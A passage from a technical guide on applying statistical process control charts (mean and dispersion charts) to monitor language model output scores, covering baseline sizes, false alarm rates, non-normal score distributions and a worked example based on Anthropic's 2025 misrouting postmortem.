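
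### How many batches the baseline needs

Even a clean baseline only estimates the mean and standard deviation. Textbooks long recommended 20 to 30 batches of five for the baseline. Quesenberry (1992), in *On the Sample Size Problem for X and X Shewhart Control Charts*, tested this advice by simulation. Each run drew a baseline of normally distributed scores in batches of five, calculated the limits, and counted further batches until the first false alarm on the mean chart.

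With exact limits, the wait for a false alarm has a mean of 370 batches and a standard deviation of about the same size. With limits calculated from 100 baseline batches, the mean was 381 and the standard deviation 419. With 30 baseline batches, the figures were 403 and 563, and with five they were 1,347 and 9,173. A few extremely long waits raise the average, but very short waits also become more common, so the longer average is not an improvement.

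From this work came a rule of thumb, which Does, Goedhart and Woodall (2020), in *On the Design of Control Charts with Guaranteed Conditional Performance*, attribute to Quesenberry: the baseline should contain at least

400/(n − 1) batches

The rule gives 100 batches of five, 45 batches of ten or 17 batches of 25. Each batch contributes n − 1 degrees of freedom to the estimate of σ, so the rule amounts to 400 degrees of freedom in total.

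The rule is a little too lenient for large batches because it ignores error in the centre line. Relative to a batch's standard error, that error depends on the number of batches, not on their size. With 17 batches, the grand mean typically differs from the true mean by 1/√17, or about a quarter, of a batch's standard error. That difference alone shortens the average wait for a false alarm from 370 batches to about 290. With 100 batches, the typical difference is a tenth of a standard error, which hardly matters.

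A baseline longer than the minimum also helps capture any weekly variation in a deployed model's inputs. Seventeen days include only two or three weekends, so if customers send different documents at weekends, the baseline barely samples that variation.

### Why two teams get different false alarm rates

Quesenberry's rule makes a chart behave correctly on average across many possible baselines, but a team calculates its limits from only one, so its own chart may behave differently from that average.

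Two hypothetical teams monitor identical copies of the summariser, whose true mean is 0.82 and long-run average s is 0.12. Each collects 30 clean batches of 25. The first team gets an average s of 0.116 and the second gets 0.124, both ordinary results for baselines of this length. The first team's limits are therefore 2.9 true standard errors from the centre line, and the second team's are 3.1. If both centre lines are right, the first team will have a false alarm about every 270 batches and the second about every 520. If the first team's grand mean is off by 0.005, also an ordinary error, it will have one about every 220 batches. Neither team can tell from its own data whether its estimates are too high or too low.

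The effect is large because the limits lie far out in the tails of the distribution, where a small shift in a limit changes the false alarm probability by a large proportion. Jardim, Chakraborti and Epprecht, in *Effects of Standard Deviation Estimation on The X̅ Control Chart*, derived an exact formula for how false alarm rates vary between teams when the mean is known and each team estimates σ with a pooled standard deviation. The table uses this formula to show the average number of batches between false alarms on the mean chart for four baselines.

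| Baseline | Unluckiest 5% of teams | Luckiest 5% of teams |
|---|---|---|
| 30 batches of 5 | 135 or fewer | 1,090 or more |
| 100 batches of 5 | 211 or fewer | 664 or more |
| 30 batches of 25 | 243 or fewer | 571 or more |
| 1,000 batches of 5 | 310 or fewer | 445 or more |

The first row also shows why Quesenberry's averages are misleading. If one team has a false alarm every 135 batches and another has one every 1,090, their average wait is more than 600 batches, which looks better than 370. But together they have one false alarm for every 241 batches plotted, which is worse. Bischak and Trietsch (2007), in *The rate of false signals in X-bar control charts with estimated limits*, call the average run length confusing for charts with estimated limits and prefer to use the rate of false signals.

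In 2015 Saleh, Mahmoud and colleagues asked how much baseline data would make the differences between teams small. They concluded that no realistic amount gives confidence that a chart's average run length is close to the intended value. Jardim and colleagues report that their figure for batches of five was 1,200 batches. At one batch a day that would take more than three years, and few deployed models stay unchanged for so long. A team can start with a shorter baseline and add stable batches as they arrive. In *The effect of continuously updating control chart limits on control chart performance*, Huberts, Schoonhoven and Does (2019) found that this greatly reduces the variation between teams, provided the added batches are stable.

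### Limits that guarantee a minimum performance

Instead of collecting a huge baseline, a team can widen the limits slightly to guard against a bad estimate. Does and colleagues describe two targets for this adjustment. The first is to make the false alarm rate or the average run length correct on average across teams, though any individual team may still have an unlucky baseline. The second, which they prefer, is to give each team a high probability, such as 90%, that its own average run length will be at least 370.

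When the mean is known, the formula from Jardim and colleagues for the second target is short. In place of the usual three standard errors, the limits go at

3 / √(χ²/(m(n − 1)))

standard errors, where χ² is the value that a chi-squared variable with m(n − 1) degrees of freedom falls below 10% of the time. For 30 batches of five the result is 3.28. With ordinary three-sigma limits, a team with that baseline has only a 48% chance of reaching an average run length of 370.

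Allowing for error in the centre line as well is harder. Saleh and colleagues simulated many replacement baselines from the observed one (a bootstrap) and calculated how much wider the limits must be to perform acceptably in 90% of them. *Guaranteed In-Control Performance for the Shewhart X and X Control Charts* (2017), by Goedhart, Schoonhoven and Does, replaced the simulation with formulas that involved multiple integrals. A follow-up letter, *On guaranteed in-control performance for Shewhart X and X control charts* (2018), simplified the formulas using the theory of tolerance intervals, which are ranges built to contain a stated share of future values with a stated confidence.

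For the summariser's 30 batches of 25, the tolerance-interval approach gives a multiplier of about 3.16, so the limits widen from ±0.073 to ±0.077. The wider limits slow detection. If the true mean falls by 0.049 (two standard errors), the average wait for an alarm increases from 6.3 batches to 8.1.

*Shewhart control charts for dispersion adjusted for parameter estimation* (Goedhart, da Silva and colleagues, 2017) derives the equivalent correction for the upper limit of the dispersion chart. Its example uses 25 baseline batches of five piston rings and a target of at least 200 batches between false alarms. The unadjusted limit is 1.928 times the pooled standard deviation. Raising it by 10%, to 2.124 times, gives a 90% probability of meeting the target. However, with baselines of fewer than 50 batches of five, the adjusted charts took 40% to 100% longer to detect a 50% rise in the standard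 deviation.

The limit needs much less adjustment when batches are larger. The same formula raises the summariser's upper limit by only 3.5%, to 0.173. The ordinary limit from B4 is 0.172, so it already comes very close to guaranteeing 200 batches between false alarms.

Goedhart and colleagues adjust only the upper limit, because a fall in spread is rarely a problem in manufacturing. A team that relies on a judge should keep the lower limit too, since a judge that starts giving every summary the same rating lowers the standard deviation. Splitting the allowed false alarm rate equally between the two limits does not preserve the guarantee that holds for the upper limit alone.

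Goedhart and colleagues recommend the adjusted limits because they think performance in a stable process matters more in practice. That argument is weaker for a summariser that keeps running during an investigation, since a missed decline may do more harm than a false alarm. The adjustment is still small enough to adopt with 30 batches of 25, but with 30 batches of five it makes detection much slower, so it is better to score more outputs.

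All of these guarantees assume independent, normal scores. A longer baseline reduces the error from limited data, which Does and colleagues separate from the error from assuming the wrong distribution. If the summariser's ratings are strongly skewed, a team could collect 1,200 batches and still have the wrong false alarm rate.

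## Why the dispersion chart is read first

An analyst reads the dispersion chart first because the mean chart's limits depend on the average s. Those limits are three standard errors from the centre line only while the spread within batches stays at its baseline value, which the dispersion chart tests. The dispersion chart can be interpreted without the mean chart because each s measures a batch's spread about that batch's own mean, and so doesn't change if every score falls by the same amount. The analyst relies on the mean chart only if the spread looks stable.

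Eastern Illinois University's *INT 4843 Statistical Quality Assurance* tells students never to interpret the mean chart while the dispersion chart shows an out-of-control condition. They should first eliminate the dispersion chart's assignable causes, which in many cases clears the mean chart as well. The worked example in Minitab's software guide, *Interpret the key results for Xbar-R Chart*, follows the same order. Both texts measure spread by the range, but the same reasoning applies to s.

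Suppose an update makes the document summariser less consistent. The standard deviation of its scores rises by half, from 0.12 to 0.18, while the true mean stays at 0.82. The mean chart's limits are still 0.073 from the centre, which is now two true standard errors instead of three. The chance of a false alarm rises from 0.27% to 4.6% per batch, or one every 22 batches. A team that looked only at the mean chart would soon be investigating a decline in the mean that had not happened.

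If batches are large, the dispersion chart usually signals a change in spread before the mean chart does. With batches of 25, it has a 61% chance of raising an alarm on the first batch after the change, and the mean chart raises one first only about 3% of the time. With batches of five, the dispersion chart has a 14% chance of raising an alarm on each batch, and the mean chart raises one first about 20% of the time. When batches are small, the lack of an alarm on the dispersion chart is therefore weak evidence that the spread hasn't changed.

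A fall in spread has the opposite effect. If the judge starts avoiding extreme ratings and the standard deviation drops by a third, to 0.08, the mean chart's limits are 4.5 true standard errors from the centre. False alarms practically stop, but the chart becomes slower to detect real changes. On average, it would take 15 batches to detect a fall of 0.049 in the true mean, compared with 6.3 before the spread changed and two with recalculated limits. The dispersion chart takes about seven batches to signal a fall in spread of this size when n is 25. When n is five or less, it never signals a fall, because its lower limit is zero.

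When a team cleans its baseline, it is also better to bring the dispersion chart into control and recalculate the average s before judging the means.

### A fault that affects a tenth of requests

The dispersion chart can also catch faults that the mean chart tends to miss. Suppose the same company runs a coding assistant whose replies average 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.10. With batches of 25, the mean chart's limits are 0.79 and 0.91, and the dispersion chart's are 0.056 and 0.142. A fault then hits a tenth of requests, and the replies to those requests average 0.35. The spread within each group of replies is still 0.10. The overall mean falls by 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05, to 0.80, which is inside the limits. For a fault that lowers a fraction p of scores by an amount d, the new standard deviation is

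√(σ² + p(1 − p)d²) = √(0.10² + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.50²) ≈ 0.18

This is well above the upper limit of 0.142.

Those are long-run values, but the number of faulty replies varies from batch to batch. A batch of 25 contains 2.5 on average, but 7% of batches contain none and 24% contain four or more. With this variation included, the dispersion chart alone raises an alarm on 43% of days, both charts do on 37%, the mean chart alone does on fewer than 1%, and neither does on the remaining 19%. The mean chart can therefore detect the fault, but the dispersion chart is more than twice as likely to signal it on any given day.

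The advantage depends on how the damage is distributed. In each row of the table the average falls by 0.05.

| Change in scores | New standard deviation | Mean chart alarm, per day | Dispersion chart alarm, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reply falls by 0.05 | 0.10 | 31% | under 1% |
| Half of replies fall by 0.10 | 0.11 | 33% | 3% |
| A tenth of replies fall by 0.50 | 0.18 | 37% | 80% |

The dispersion chart is good at finding rare, severe failures because the variance a fault adds depends on the square of the fall in score. If a fault lowers scores by 0.50, the true standard deviation crosses its upper limit once about 4% of requests are affected, while the true mean doesn't cross its lower limit until 12% are. If a fault lowers the scores of a tenth of replies by only 0.10, neither chart is much use.

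### Anthropic's misrouted requests

A partial fault like this occurred at Anthropic on 5 August 2025, when a bug began sending some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for a forthcoming version with a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) reports that the bug initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the misrouting, which reached 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic fixed the routing logic on 4 September and finished distributing the fix on 18 September.

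Anthropic did not publish how far the quality of the misrouted replies fell. If they had scored 0.50 lower, as in the coding assistant example, the two charts would have behaved as follows with batches of 25:

| Share of requests misrouted | Fall in the average | Mean chart alarm, per batch | Dispersion chart alarm, per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.004 | 1% | 9% |
| 16% | 0.08 | 67% | 94% |

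The second row applies only to batches collected within the worst hour, since a batch spread over the whole day would have contained a smaller share of misrouted requests. A real monitor would also do worse than the first row suggests. At 0.8%, most dispersion alarms would come from one very bad reply in a batch, and a team might reasonably have dismissed such an alarm because most systems occasionally produce a reply that bad anyway.

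The routing was also "sticky", so once one message went to the wrong server, the follow-up messages probably did too. This makes it important to sample from many conversations. If 0.8% of conversations are affected, a batch of 25 replies from 25 conversations has an 18% chance of including an affected conversation, while a batch with five replies from each of five conversations has a 4% chance.

The fault lasted a month partly because it was hard to see in averages. Anthropic's public incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), describes the affected share as a "small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Two other intermittent bugs overlapped with it. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, and the other could make a prompt fail on one request and succeed on the next. According to InfoQ, Anthropic said the three bugs together produced a "confusing mix of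 reports" with no single apparent cause. The dispersion chart is best at detecting rare failures like these, scattered among normal replies.

But the chart would have worked only if the degradation had changed the scores. McAllister explains that Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A judge that rated only the final answer might have given a recovered reply nearly full marks, leaving both the mean and the spread almost unchanged. Scoring each step would have been more useful. Anthropic's remedies were to use more sensitive evaluations and to run them continuously on its production systems.

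### What to do for each combination of signals

Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend planning in advance what to do after an alarm, which may be a full investigation or just closer attention to the process. The plan for the paired charts can be short.

| Dispersion chart | Mean chart | Usual explanation | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No alarm | No sign of a change | Carry on |
| No alarm | Alarm | Most scores have moved by a similar amount | Look for something that affects all traffic, including the judge |
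| High | No alarm | Some requests are failing, or results have become less consistent | Read the lowest-scoring replies |
| High | Alarm | A larger partial fault, or a noisier process with the same mean | Investigate the spread first, then check the mean against the batch's own standard error |
| Low | Alarm or no alarm | The judge or the model has become more uniform | Look for repeated ratings or repeated replies |

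The check in the fourth row divides the fall in the mean by s/√n, using the s of the batch itself instead of the baseline's. For normal scores in batches of 25, a result beyond about 3.3 is as unlikely as a point outside three-sigma limits. (The threshold is higher than three because a single batch gives only a rough estimate of the spread.) For the two baseline days when the summariser's document store was offline, the results are

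(0.82 − 0.66)/(0.22/5) = 3.6 and (0.82 − 0.70)/(0.20/5) = 3.0

The first day's fall is clear even after allowing for the larger spread, while the second day's is only just small enough to be noise. Eastern Illinois University's "never" is therefore too strict. An alarm on the dispersion chart makes the mean chart's usual limits wrong, but the batch still contains evidence about the mean. When the spread has fallen, those limits are too wide, so a mean chart alarm is even stronger evidence than usual, though the lack of one means little.

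A dispersion alarm that lasts one day and is followed by alarms on the mean chart points to a change that began partway through the first day's batch. If a fault lowers every reply's score by 0.20 from midday onwards, that day's batch mixes normal and lowered scores. The coding assistant's mean drops to 0.75, and its standard deviation rises to about 0.14, right at the limit. The next day the fault lowers every score equally, so the standard deviation returns to 0.10 and only the mean chart raises an alarm.

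Using two charts roughly doubles the false alarm rate. With normal scores and batches of 25, the dispersion chart has a false alarm rate of about 0.28%, mostly from its upper limit, and the combined rate is about 0.55%. With batches of five, the combined rate is 0.66%, or one false alarm every 150 batches. A team that wants 370 batches between false alarms from the pair can move the mean chart's limits to 3.2 standard errors and widen the dispersion chart's limits to give the same false alarm rate as the mean chart.

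The x-bar and s charts are independent only if the scores are normal. In that case, both charts give a false alarm on the same batch about once in 130,000 batches, so an alarm on both almost certainly reflects a real change.

### When the mean and the spread move together

For normal scores, the mean of a batch carries no information about its standard deviation. No other distribution has this property. The link between the two is easiest to see in the covariance of the mean and the variance s²:

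Cov(mean, s²) = m₃/n

where m₃ is the third central moment, the average cubed distance of a score from the true mean. It is negative when the scores have a long lower tail. The formula takes only a few lines to derive. Measure the scores x from their true mean, so that

(n − 1)s² = Σx² − n × mean²

If we multiply both sides by the batch mean and take long-run averages, the first term on the right becomes m₃ and the second becomes m₃/n. Dividing their difference by n − 1 gives m₃/n.

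Larger batches reduce the covariance but don't make the two charts any more independent, because the mean and s² themselves also vary less. Their correlation is

skewness / √(excess kurtosis + 2n/(n − 1))

where skewness is m₃/σ³ and excess kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are. The batch size hardly matters. Judges' scores often cluster near the top of the scale with a tail of poor replies. For a moderately skewed distribution of this kind, with a skewness of −1 and an excess kurtosis of 1.5, the correlation is about −0.53 whether the batch has 25 scores or 2,500. A batch that happens to contain several poor replies will have both a low mean and a large s. Double alarms then occur by chance much more often than once in 130,000 batches, and the second alarm adds less evidence than it seems to.

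A real change can also move both charts. Scores near the top of a scale seldom all fall by the same amount. If they did, s would stay the same, however skewed the distribution. Suppose each reply's shortfall from a perfect score of 1 follows an exponential distribution, in which small shortfalls are common and large ones rare. An average shortfall of 0.10 gives a mean score of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.10. If a general decline in quality raises the average shortfall to 0.15, the mean falls to 0.85 and the standard deviation rises to 0.15. With batches of 25 and the usual limits, the new mean is still above its lower limit of 0.84, but the new standard deviation exceeds its upper limit of 0.142.

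On the charts, this general decline looks just like the fault that hit a tenth of the coding assistant's requests. A team that followed the table would look for a failing server or task and might not find one. A histogram of scores from several batches can distinguish the two, because the partial fault produces a second cluster around 0.35, while the general decline stretches the whole tail. Pass-or-fail scores are the extreme case, because their mean determines s.

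Reading the s chart first is still useful when scores are skewed, but the textbook explanation for it is not quite right. A change in spread does make the x-bar chart's limits wrong, but that change may result from a shift in the mean, in which case there is no separate cause to eliminate first.

### One combined chart or two

Some statisticians would replace the pair with a single chart. Chen and Cheng (1998), in *Max Chart*, proposed a well-known version. It converts each batch's mean and standard deviation to the same scale and plots whichever is further from normal:

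U = (mean − μ)/(σ/√n)

V = the standard normal value with the same cumulative probability as the observed s

M = the larger of |U| and |V|

For example, if s is so large that only 0.1% of stable batches would exceed it, V is 3.1. An upper limit of 3.2 for M gives one false alarm every 370 batches for the two halves of the scheme combined. In the coding assistant example, a batch with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.18 has a U of −2.5 and a V of about 5.1. M is therefore about 5.1, which is above the limit, so the chart raises an alarm.

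Chen and Cheng found the Max chart as effective as separate x-bar and s charts. Ajadi and Riaz (2017) object that using two charts is time-consuming and inconvenient. That was a reasonable complaint when people plotted points by hand, but it matters little when a monitor computes and draws both charts automatically.

Costa and Rahim (2006), in *A synthetic control chart for monitoring the process mean and variance*, make a stronger claim for a different single chart, reporting that it always detects disturbances faster than a mean chart paired with a range chart. A synthetic chart raises an alarm when two suspicious batches occur close together. Zwetsloot and colleagues warn that some synthetic charts perform well in tests where the fault is present from the start of monitoring, but poorly when it begins later. That criticism mostly doesn't apply to Costa and Rahim's result, because they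 calculated the steady-state average run length, which assumes that the chart has already been running for some time. But their comparison used ranges, which measure spread inefficiently in large batches. A chart that needs two suspicious batches is also a poor choice for faults that last a single hour or day.

Zwetsloot and colleagues prefer to monitor the mean and the spread separately, which they say is far easier to interpret and prevents some changes from masking others. They advise against monitoring a capability index (a ratio comparing the process with its specification) or the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). For example, if the mean falls from 0.80 to 0.40 and the standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.05, the coefficient of variation stays at 0.125 even though the mean has halved.

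The masking objection doesn't apply to the Max chart, which they do not mention, because M is the larger of two distances and a change in the mean cannot cancel a change in the spread. Their point about interpretation still holds, since M has no direction and a team must go back to U and V to learn whether scores rose, fell or spread out. A reading order is also still needed, because U uses the baseline σ and, like the mean chart, becomes unreliable whenever the spread changes.

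Combined charts also rely heavily on assumptions that language model scores tend to violate. *Contributions to joint monitoring of location and scale parameters* notes that the vast majority of joint schemes assume normal data with a known mean and variance. The Max chart uses the normal distribution to convert s to V, so a skewed batch can have a very large V even when nothing has changed. The ordinary dispersion chart has a similar problem, but it shows s in the units of the score, so an analyst can compare it with past batches.

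*Joint Monitoring of Process Mean and Variance* (Gan, 1995) supports keeping separate charts for the mean and the variance. Gan compared several schemes and found some inadequate, but a pair of charts that gave recent batches more weight than older ones performed well against several types of change. Both charts were two-sided, so the pair could also detect a fall in spread.

For a single deployed model, the pair of charts is better, because most of the useful information is in which chart raised the alarm and in which direction. The Max chart makes more sense for a company with hundreds of deployments, where engineers could rank them all by M each morning and open the two separate charts for any deployment above 3.2.

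## Scores that are not normally distributed

The constants A3, B3 and B4 assume normal scores, but scores of language model outputs are rarely normal. Factory measurements often aren't either. Schoonhoven and Does (2010) report in *The x-bar control chart under non-normality* that most of the 235 quality control applications examined by Alwan and Roberts violated the assumptions of normality and independence. Non-normality usually has mild effects on the mean chart, which larger batches reduce, but it can have severe effects on the dispersion chart, where larger batches don't help.

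### Four common shapes

Pass-or-fail scores take only two values. If 95% of replies pass, the rare failures form a long lower tail, giving the scores a skewness of −4.1 and an excess kurtosis of 15.

Five-point ratings are distributed a little more smoothly than pass-or-fail scores. If a judge gives 60% fives, 25% fours, 8% threes, 4% twos and 3% ones, the ratings have a skewness of −1.7 and an excess kurtosis of 2.5. If a judge gives nearly every reply the same rating, the distribution is closer to that of pass-or-fail scores.

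Ratings on a finer scale pile up near the top if most replies are good. Wheeler (2015), in *Process Behavior Charts for Non-Normal Data, Part 1*, notes that data that pile up against a boundary tend to be skewed. In the exponential version of the coding assistant, scores fall short of a perfect 1 by 0.10 on average and have a skewness of −2 and an excess kurtosis of 6.

Reply lengths have a long upper tail. A common model is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the length is normally distributed. If the logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.5, about one reply in six is more than 1.65 times the median length, and the excess kurtosis of the lengths is 5.9. If the standard deviation is 1, about one in six is more than 2.7 times the median, and the excess kurtosis is 111.

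### What averaging does for the mean chart

By the central limit theorem, the distribution of the average of n independent scores approaches a normal distribution as n grows, whatever the shape of the scores' distribution, provided its variance is finite. The skewness of a batch average equals the skewness of a single score divided by √n, and its excess kurtosis equals that of a single score divided by n. For the coding assistant, skewness shrinks from −2 for single scores to −0.4 for averages of 25, and excess kurtosis shrinks from 6 to 0.24.

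As batches get larger, the distribution of batch averages becomes close to normal in the middle long before it does in the tails, where the control limits are. For the coding assistant, 31.4% of batch averages lie more than one standard error from the centre, close to the 31.7% expected under a normal distribution. But 0.45% lie more than three standard errors away, compared with an expected 0.27%. The mean chart therefore gives a false alarm about every 220 batches instead of every 370, nearly always at the lower limit. With batches of 100, the total false alarm rate is almost right, at 0.32%, but the lower limit still produces about six times as many false alarms as the upper one.

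An Edgeworth expansion, which corrects the normal approximation for skewness and kurtosis, gives a convenient estimate for other shapes. If the team knows the true standard deviation, the mean chart's false alarm rate in percent is roughly

0.27 + (0.66 × excess kurtosis + 0.22 × skewness²)/n

For the coding assistant, the approximation gives 0.46, close to the exact figure. The approximation is unreliable when the tail is very long and the batches are small.

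Simulations of moderately skewed data are also fairly reassuring. Schilling and Nelson concluded in 1976 that batches of at least four keep the false alarm rate at or below 1.4%. Schoonhoven and Does studied the more realistic case in which the limits come from a baseline, in their case 20 batches of six. They set the limits to give a rate of 0.27% for normal data. With exponential data, the rate was 1.3% when the limits were calculated from the average s and 1.0% when they were calculated from the pooled standard deviation.

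The two estimates differ because c4 is also calculated for normal scores. In batches of six, the average s is 0.952σ for normal scores but only 0.885σ for exponential ones, so dividing by the usual c4 makes the limits 7% too narrow for exponential scores. The pooled standard deviation has almost no bias of this kind, which is another reason to switch to it once the baseline is clean.

When scores have very long tails, even large batches can produce more false alarms than intended. Huberts, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2018), in *The performance of X̄ control charts for large non-normally distributed datasets*, calculated limits from the spread of the batch averages themselves, so the bias in s did not affect the limits. They aimed for an average of 1,000 batches between false alarms. With lognormal scores whose logarithms had a standard deviation of 1, the average was about 150 for batches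 of 50 scores and still only 600 to 650 for batches of 1,000. When they aimed for 370 instead, batches of 1,000 gave 287 with the longest baseline, close to the 284 predicted by the formula above. For the milder shapes in their study, batches of 100 were enough.

A longer baseline doesn't solve this problem and can make it look worse. Huberts and colleagues also tried widened limits designed so that only 10% of teams would average fewer than 370 batches between false alarms. They tested these limits on batches of 50 from a heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with four degrees of freedom. With 30 baseline batches, 17% of teams missed the target, and with 200 baseline batches, 40% did. Limits based on a short baseline are widened more to allow for estimation error, and the extra width had also offset some of the error from assuming a normal distribution.

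### Why larger batches don't rescue the dispersion chart

As batches grow, s becomes approximately normal, but the s chart's limits can still be wrong because B3 and B4 rely on a formula for the standard deviation of s that is correct only for normal scores.

The correct formula takes a few steps. If we measure the scores x from their true mean, the variance of a batch can be written as

s² = (1/n) Σ xᵢ² − (1/(n(n − 1))) Σ xᵢxⱼ

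where the second sum covers every pair of different scores, in both orders. The two parts are uncorrelated. Multiplying a square by a product of two different scores always leaves at least one score that appears only once, and the average of such a term is zero. Their variances can therefore simply be added.

For the first part, write k for the excess kurtosis. By definition the average of x⁴ is (3 + k)σ⁴, so the variance of x² is (2 + k)σ⁴, and the first part contributes (2 + k)σ⁴/n. For the second, there are n(n − 1)/2 distinct products, each with variance σ⁴ and each counted twice, which gives 2σ⁴/(n(n − 1)). The total is

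Var(s²) = σ⁴(2/(n − 1) + k/n)

Normal scores have k = 0, which leaves only the first term. The standard deviation of s is roughly that of s² divided by 2σ, so the true value exceeds the textbook one by a factor of about

√(1 + k(n − 1)/(2n)), which tends to √(1 + k/2)

Batch size has little effect on the ratio between the actual standard deviation of s and the one the limits assume, because larger batches make s less variable but also narrow the limits at about the same rate. For exponential scores this ratio approaches 2 as batches grow, so limits meant to be three standard deviations from the centre are really at about 1.5. About 9% of the coding assistant's batches of 25 would signal with nothing wrong, and the figure would rise to 13% with very large batches.

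The table compares the false alarm rates of the two charts. The mean chart's limits use the true standard deviation.

| Scores | Excess kurtosis | Mean chart, batches of 25 | Dispersion chart, very large batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Five-point ratings, 60% fives | 2.5 | 0.3% | 5% |
| Lognormal lengths, logarithms with standard deviation 0.5 | 5.9 | 0.5% | 13% |
| Exponential shortfall from a perfect score | 6 | 0.5% | 13% |
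| Pass or fail, 95% pass | 15 | 0.7% | 30% |

The limits can also be far too wide. At a pass rate of 50%, pass/fail scores have an excess kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible value, and the factor tends to zero. The s chart then almost never signals, even if the model drifts.

Figueiredo and Gomes (2009), in *Monitoring Industrial Processes with Robust Control Charts*, found the same contrast in simulations, although they measured spread by the range. For data from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric but has heavier tails than the normal, increasing the batch size from five to ten reduced the mean chart's false alarm rate from 0.62% to 0.47% but raised the range chart's rate from 2.7% to 4.6%.

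Standard software may give no warning of this. *Variables Control Charts*, a paper on the automatic checks in Minitab's statistical software, explains that the program doesn't check normality for the paired charts because non-normal data barely raised the false alarm rate in simulations. But those simulations covered the mean chart and a chart of individual values, not the dispersion chart, which the program also uses to raise alarms. One test distribution was Student's t with three degrees of freedom, for which the mean chart's false alarm rate was 1.1% with batches of five. That distribution has infinite excess kurtosis, so a dispersion chart's false alarm rate would keep rising as batches grew.

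A team can check its own baseline quickly. For normal scores in batches of 25, the standard deviation of the batches' s values should be about 14.5% of their average. If it is closer to 29%, the limits are only half as wide as they should be. (A spread that really changed during the baseline would have the same effect, so the check works only on a clean one.)

### Pass-or-fail scores on both charts

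The worst case in the table can be calculated exactly. Suppose each reply fails with probability 5%, independently of the others, and a team plots batches of 25 on both charts. Its baseline is long enough to give the correct average s, which is 0.181. The usual constants then put the x-bar chart's lower limit at 0.8404 and the s chart's limits at 0.102 and 0.259. The x-bar chart's upper limit is above 1, the highest possible mean, so no batch can cross it.

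| Failures in the batch | Probability | Batch average | s | Mean chart | Dispersion chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.7% | 1.00 | 0 | No alarm | Alarm, low |
| 1 | 36.5% | 0.96 | 0.200 | No alarm | No alarm |
| 2 | 23.1% | 0.92 | 0.277 | No alarm | Alarm, high |
| 3 | 9.3% | 0.88 | 0.332 | No alarm | Alarm, high |
| 4 or more | 3.4% | 0.84 or less | 0.374 or more | Alarm | Alarm, high |

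Only a batch with exactly one failure stays inside the dispersion limits. More than 63% of batches, including every batch with no failures, therefore signal although nothing has changed. Even with 500 replies per batch, about a third would still signal.

The mean chart is much better, but its false alarm rate of 3.4% is still one every 29 batches. That exceeds Schilling and Nelson's 1.4%, even though these batches are six times as large as their minimum, so their rule doesn't extend to scores this skewed. Most of the excess comes from using the average s, which is 0.181, while the true standard deviation is 0.218. Dividing by c4 corrects very little of the difference. With the true value, the lower limit would be 0.819, a batch would need five failures to cross it, and the rate would be 0.7%. A batch with four failures is only 0.0004 below the current limit of 0.8404, so an ordinary error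 in the baseline could change the rate from 3.4% to 0.7%.

Even with correct limits, the s chart would add nothing here, because a batch's pass rate determines its s. The right tool is the p-chart. Zwetsloot and colleagues note that its limits come from the binomial distribution, but the usual version still places them three standard errors from the centre, which here triggers an alarm at five or more failures. Choosing the threshold directly from the binomial probabilities is more accurate. An alarm at five or more failures is false about once in 140 batches, and an alarm at six or more about once in 820. No threshold gives a rate of exactly one in 370, because failures come in whole numbers. If the failure rate triples to 15%, the lower threshold detects the change in 32% of batches and the higher one in 16%. These figures assume independent failures, and binomial limits are too narrow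 if the underlying pass rate varies from day to day.

Batches of 25 replies cannot show an improvement, because more than a quarter of them are perfect even when the model has not improved. A batch would need at least 129 replies for a perfect score to be as unlikely as a point below the lower three-sigma limit is when scores are normally distributed.

### Whether the charts need normal scores

Quality engineers have argued since the 1930s about whether control charts require normally distributed data, and Donald Wheeler is the best-known opponent of that requirement. In *Shewhart and the Probability Approach*, Wheeler and Neave (2015) agree with Shewhart that the limits are ultimately justified because they work in practice. Wheeler gives a fuller argument in a Quality Digest article (2015). Setting an exact false alarm rate requires knowing the distribution, and Shewhart thought engineers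 almost never know it in enough detail, so he fixed the limits at three standard deviations and let the false alarm rate vary. Wheeler adds that it cannot vary much, because no distribution with a single mound has more than 1.9% of its values outside those limits. JMP's *Probability Limits on Control Charts* gives similar figures, with 98.2% of lognormal values inside.

Wheeler also shows that fitting a distribution to the data can be unreliable. He fitted a flexible model to 25 computer-generated values from a normal distribution, one of them unusually large. The fitted curve matched the data's mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis, yet made three of the values impossible. When he moved the largest value closer to the rest, the shape of the curve changed completely. An extreme value like that may be the signal a chart is meant to detect, but a model fitted to data that include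 it treats it as routine variation.

Zwetsloot and colleagues reply that a high share of values inside the limits is not enough, because that share doesn't measure how well the chart detects changes. If the plotted statistic is heavily skewed, symmetric limits detect changes poorly on the side with the short tail. An alarm can even be less likely after a change than before it.

The coding assistant's mean chart has this defect. When nothing is wrong, it gives a false alarm about every 220 batches. If the average shortfall improves from 0.10 to 0.08, the next alarm takes about 800 batches on average, because the scores move away from the lower limit, where most of the false alarms were, but not far enough to reach the upper one. A team that mainly wants to catch declines can tolerate this, because the long tail is on the side where declines appear, and the ordinary limit there is too sensitive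 rather than too slow.

Wheeler is mostly right about the mean chart. His argument assumes that the limits are three standard deviations of the plotted value from the centre, which is true there because σ/√n is the standard deviation of the mean for independent scores with any distribution. On the dispersion chart, the textbook constants put the limits 1.5 standard deviations from the centre for exponential scores and about one for a 95% pass rate, so neither his 1.9% nor Chebyshev's 11% applies. Neave (1997), in *There's nothing normal about SPC!*, rejects the normality requirement as firmly as Wheeler does. He names the conversion factors in the standard calculations as one of two crucial arguments that statisticians give for it, and for B3 and B4 the statisticians have the better case.

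### Percentile limits

If the plotted statistic is clearly not normal, Zwetsloot and colleagues advise taking the limits from the appropriate percentiles of its distribution. A team with a clean baseline can do this without fitting a model:

1. Put all the baseline scores together, for example 750 scores from 30 batches of 25.
2. Draw 25 of them at random, allowing repeats, and calculate the average and s.
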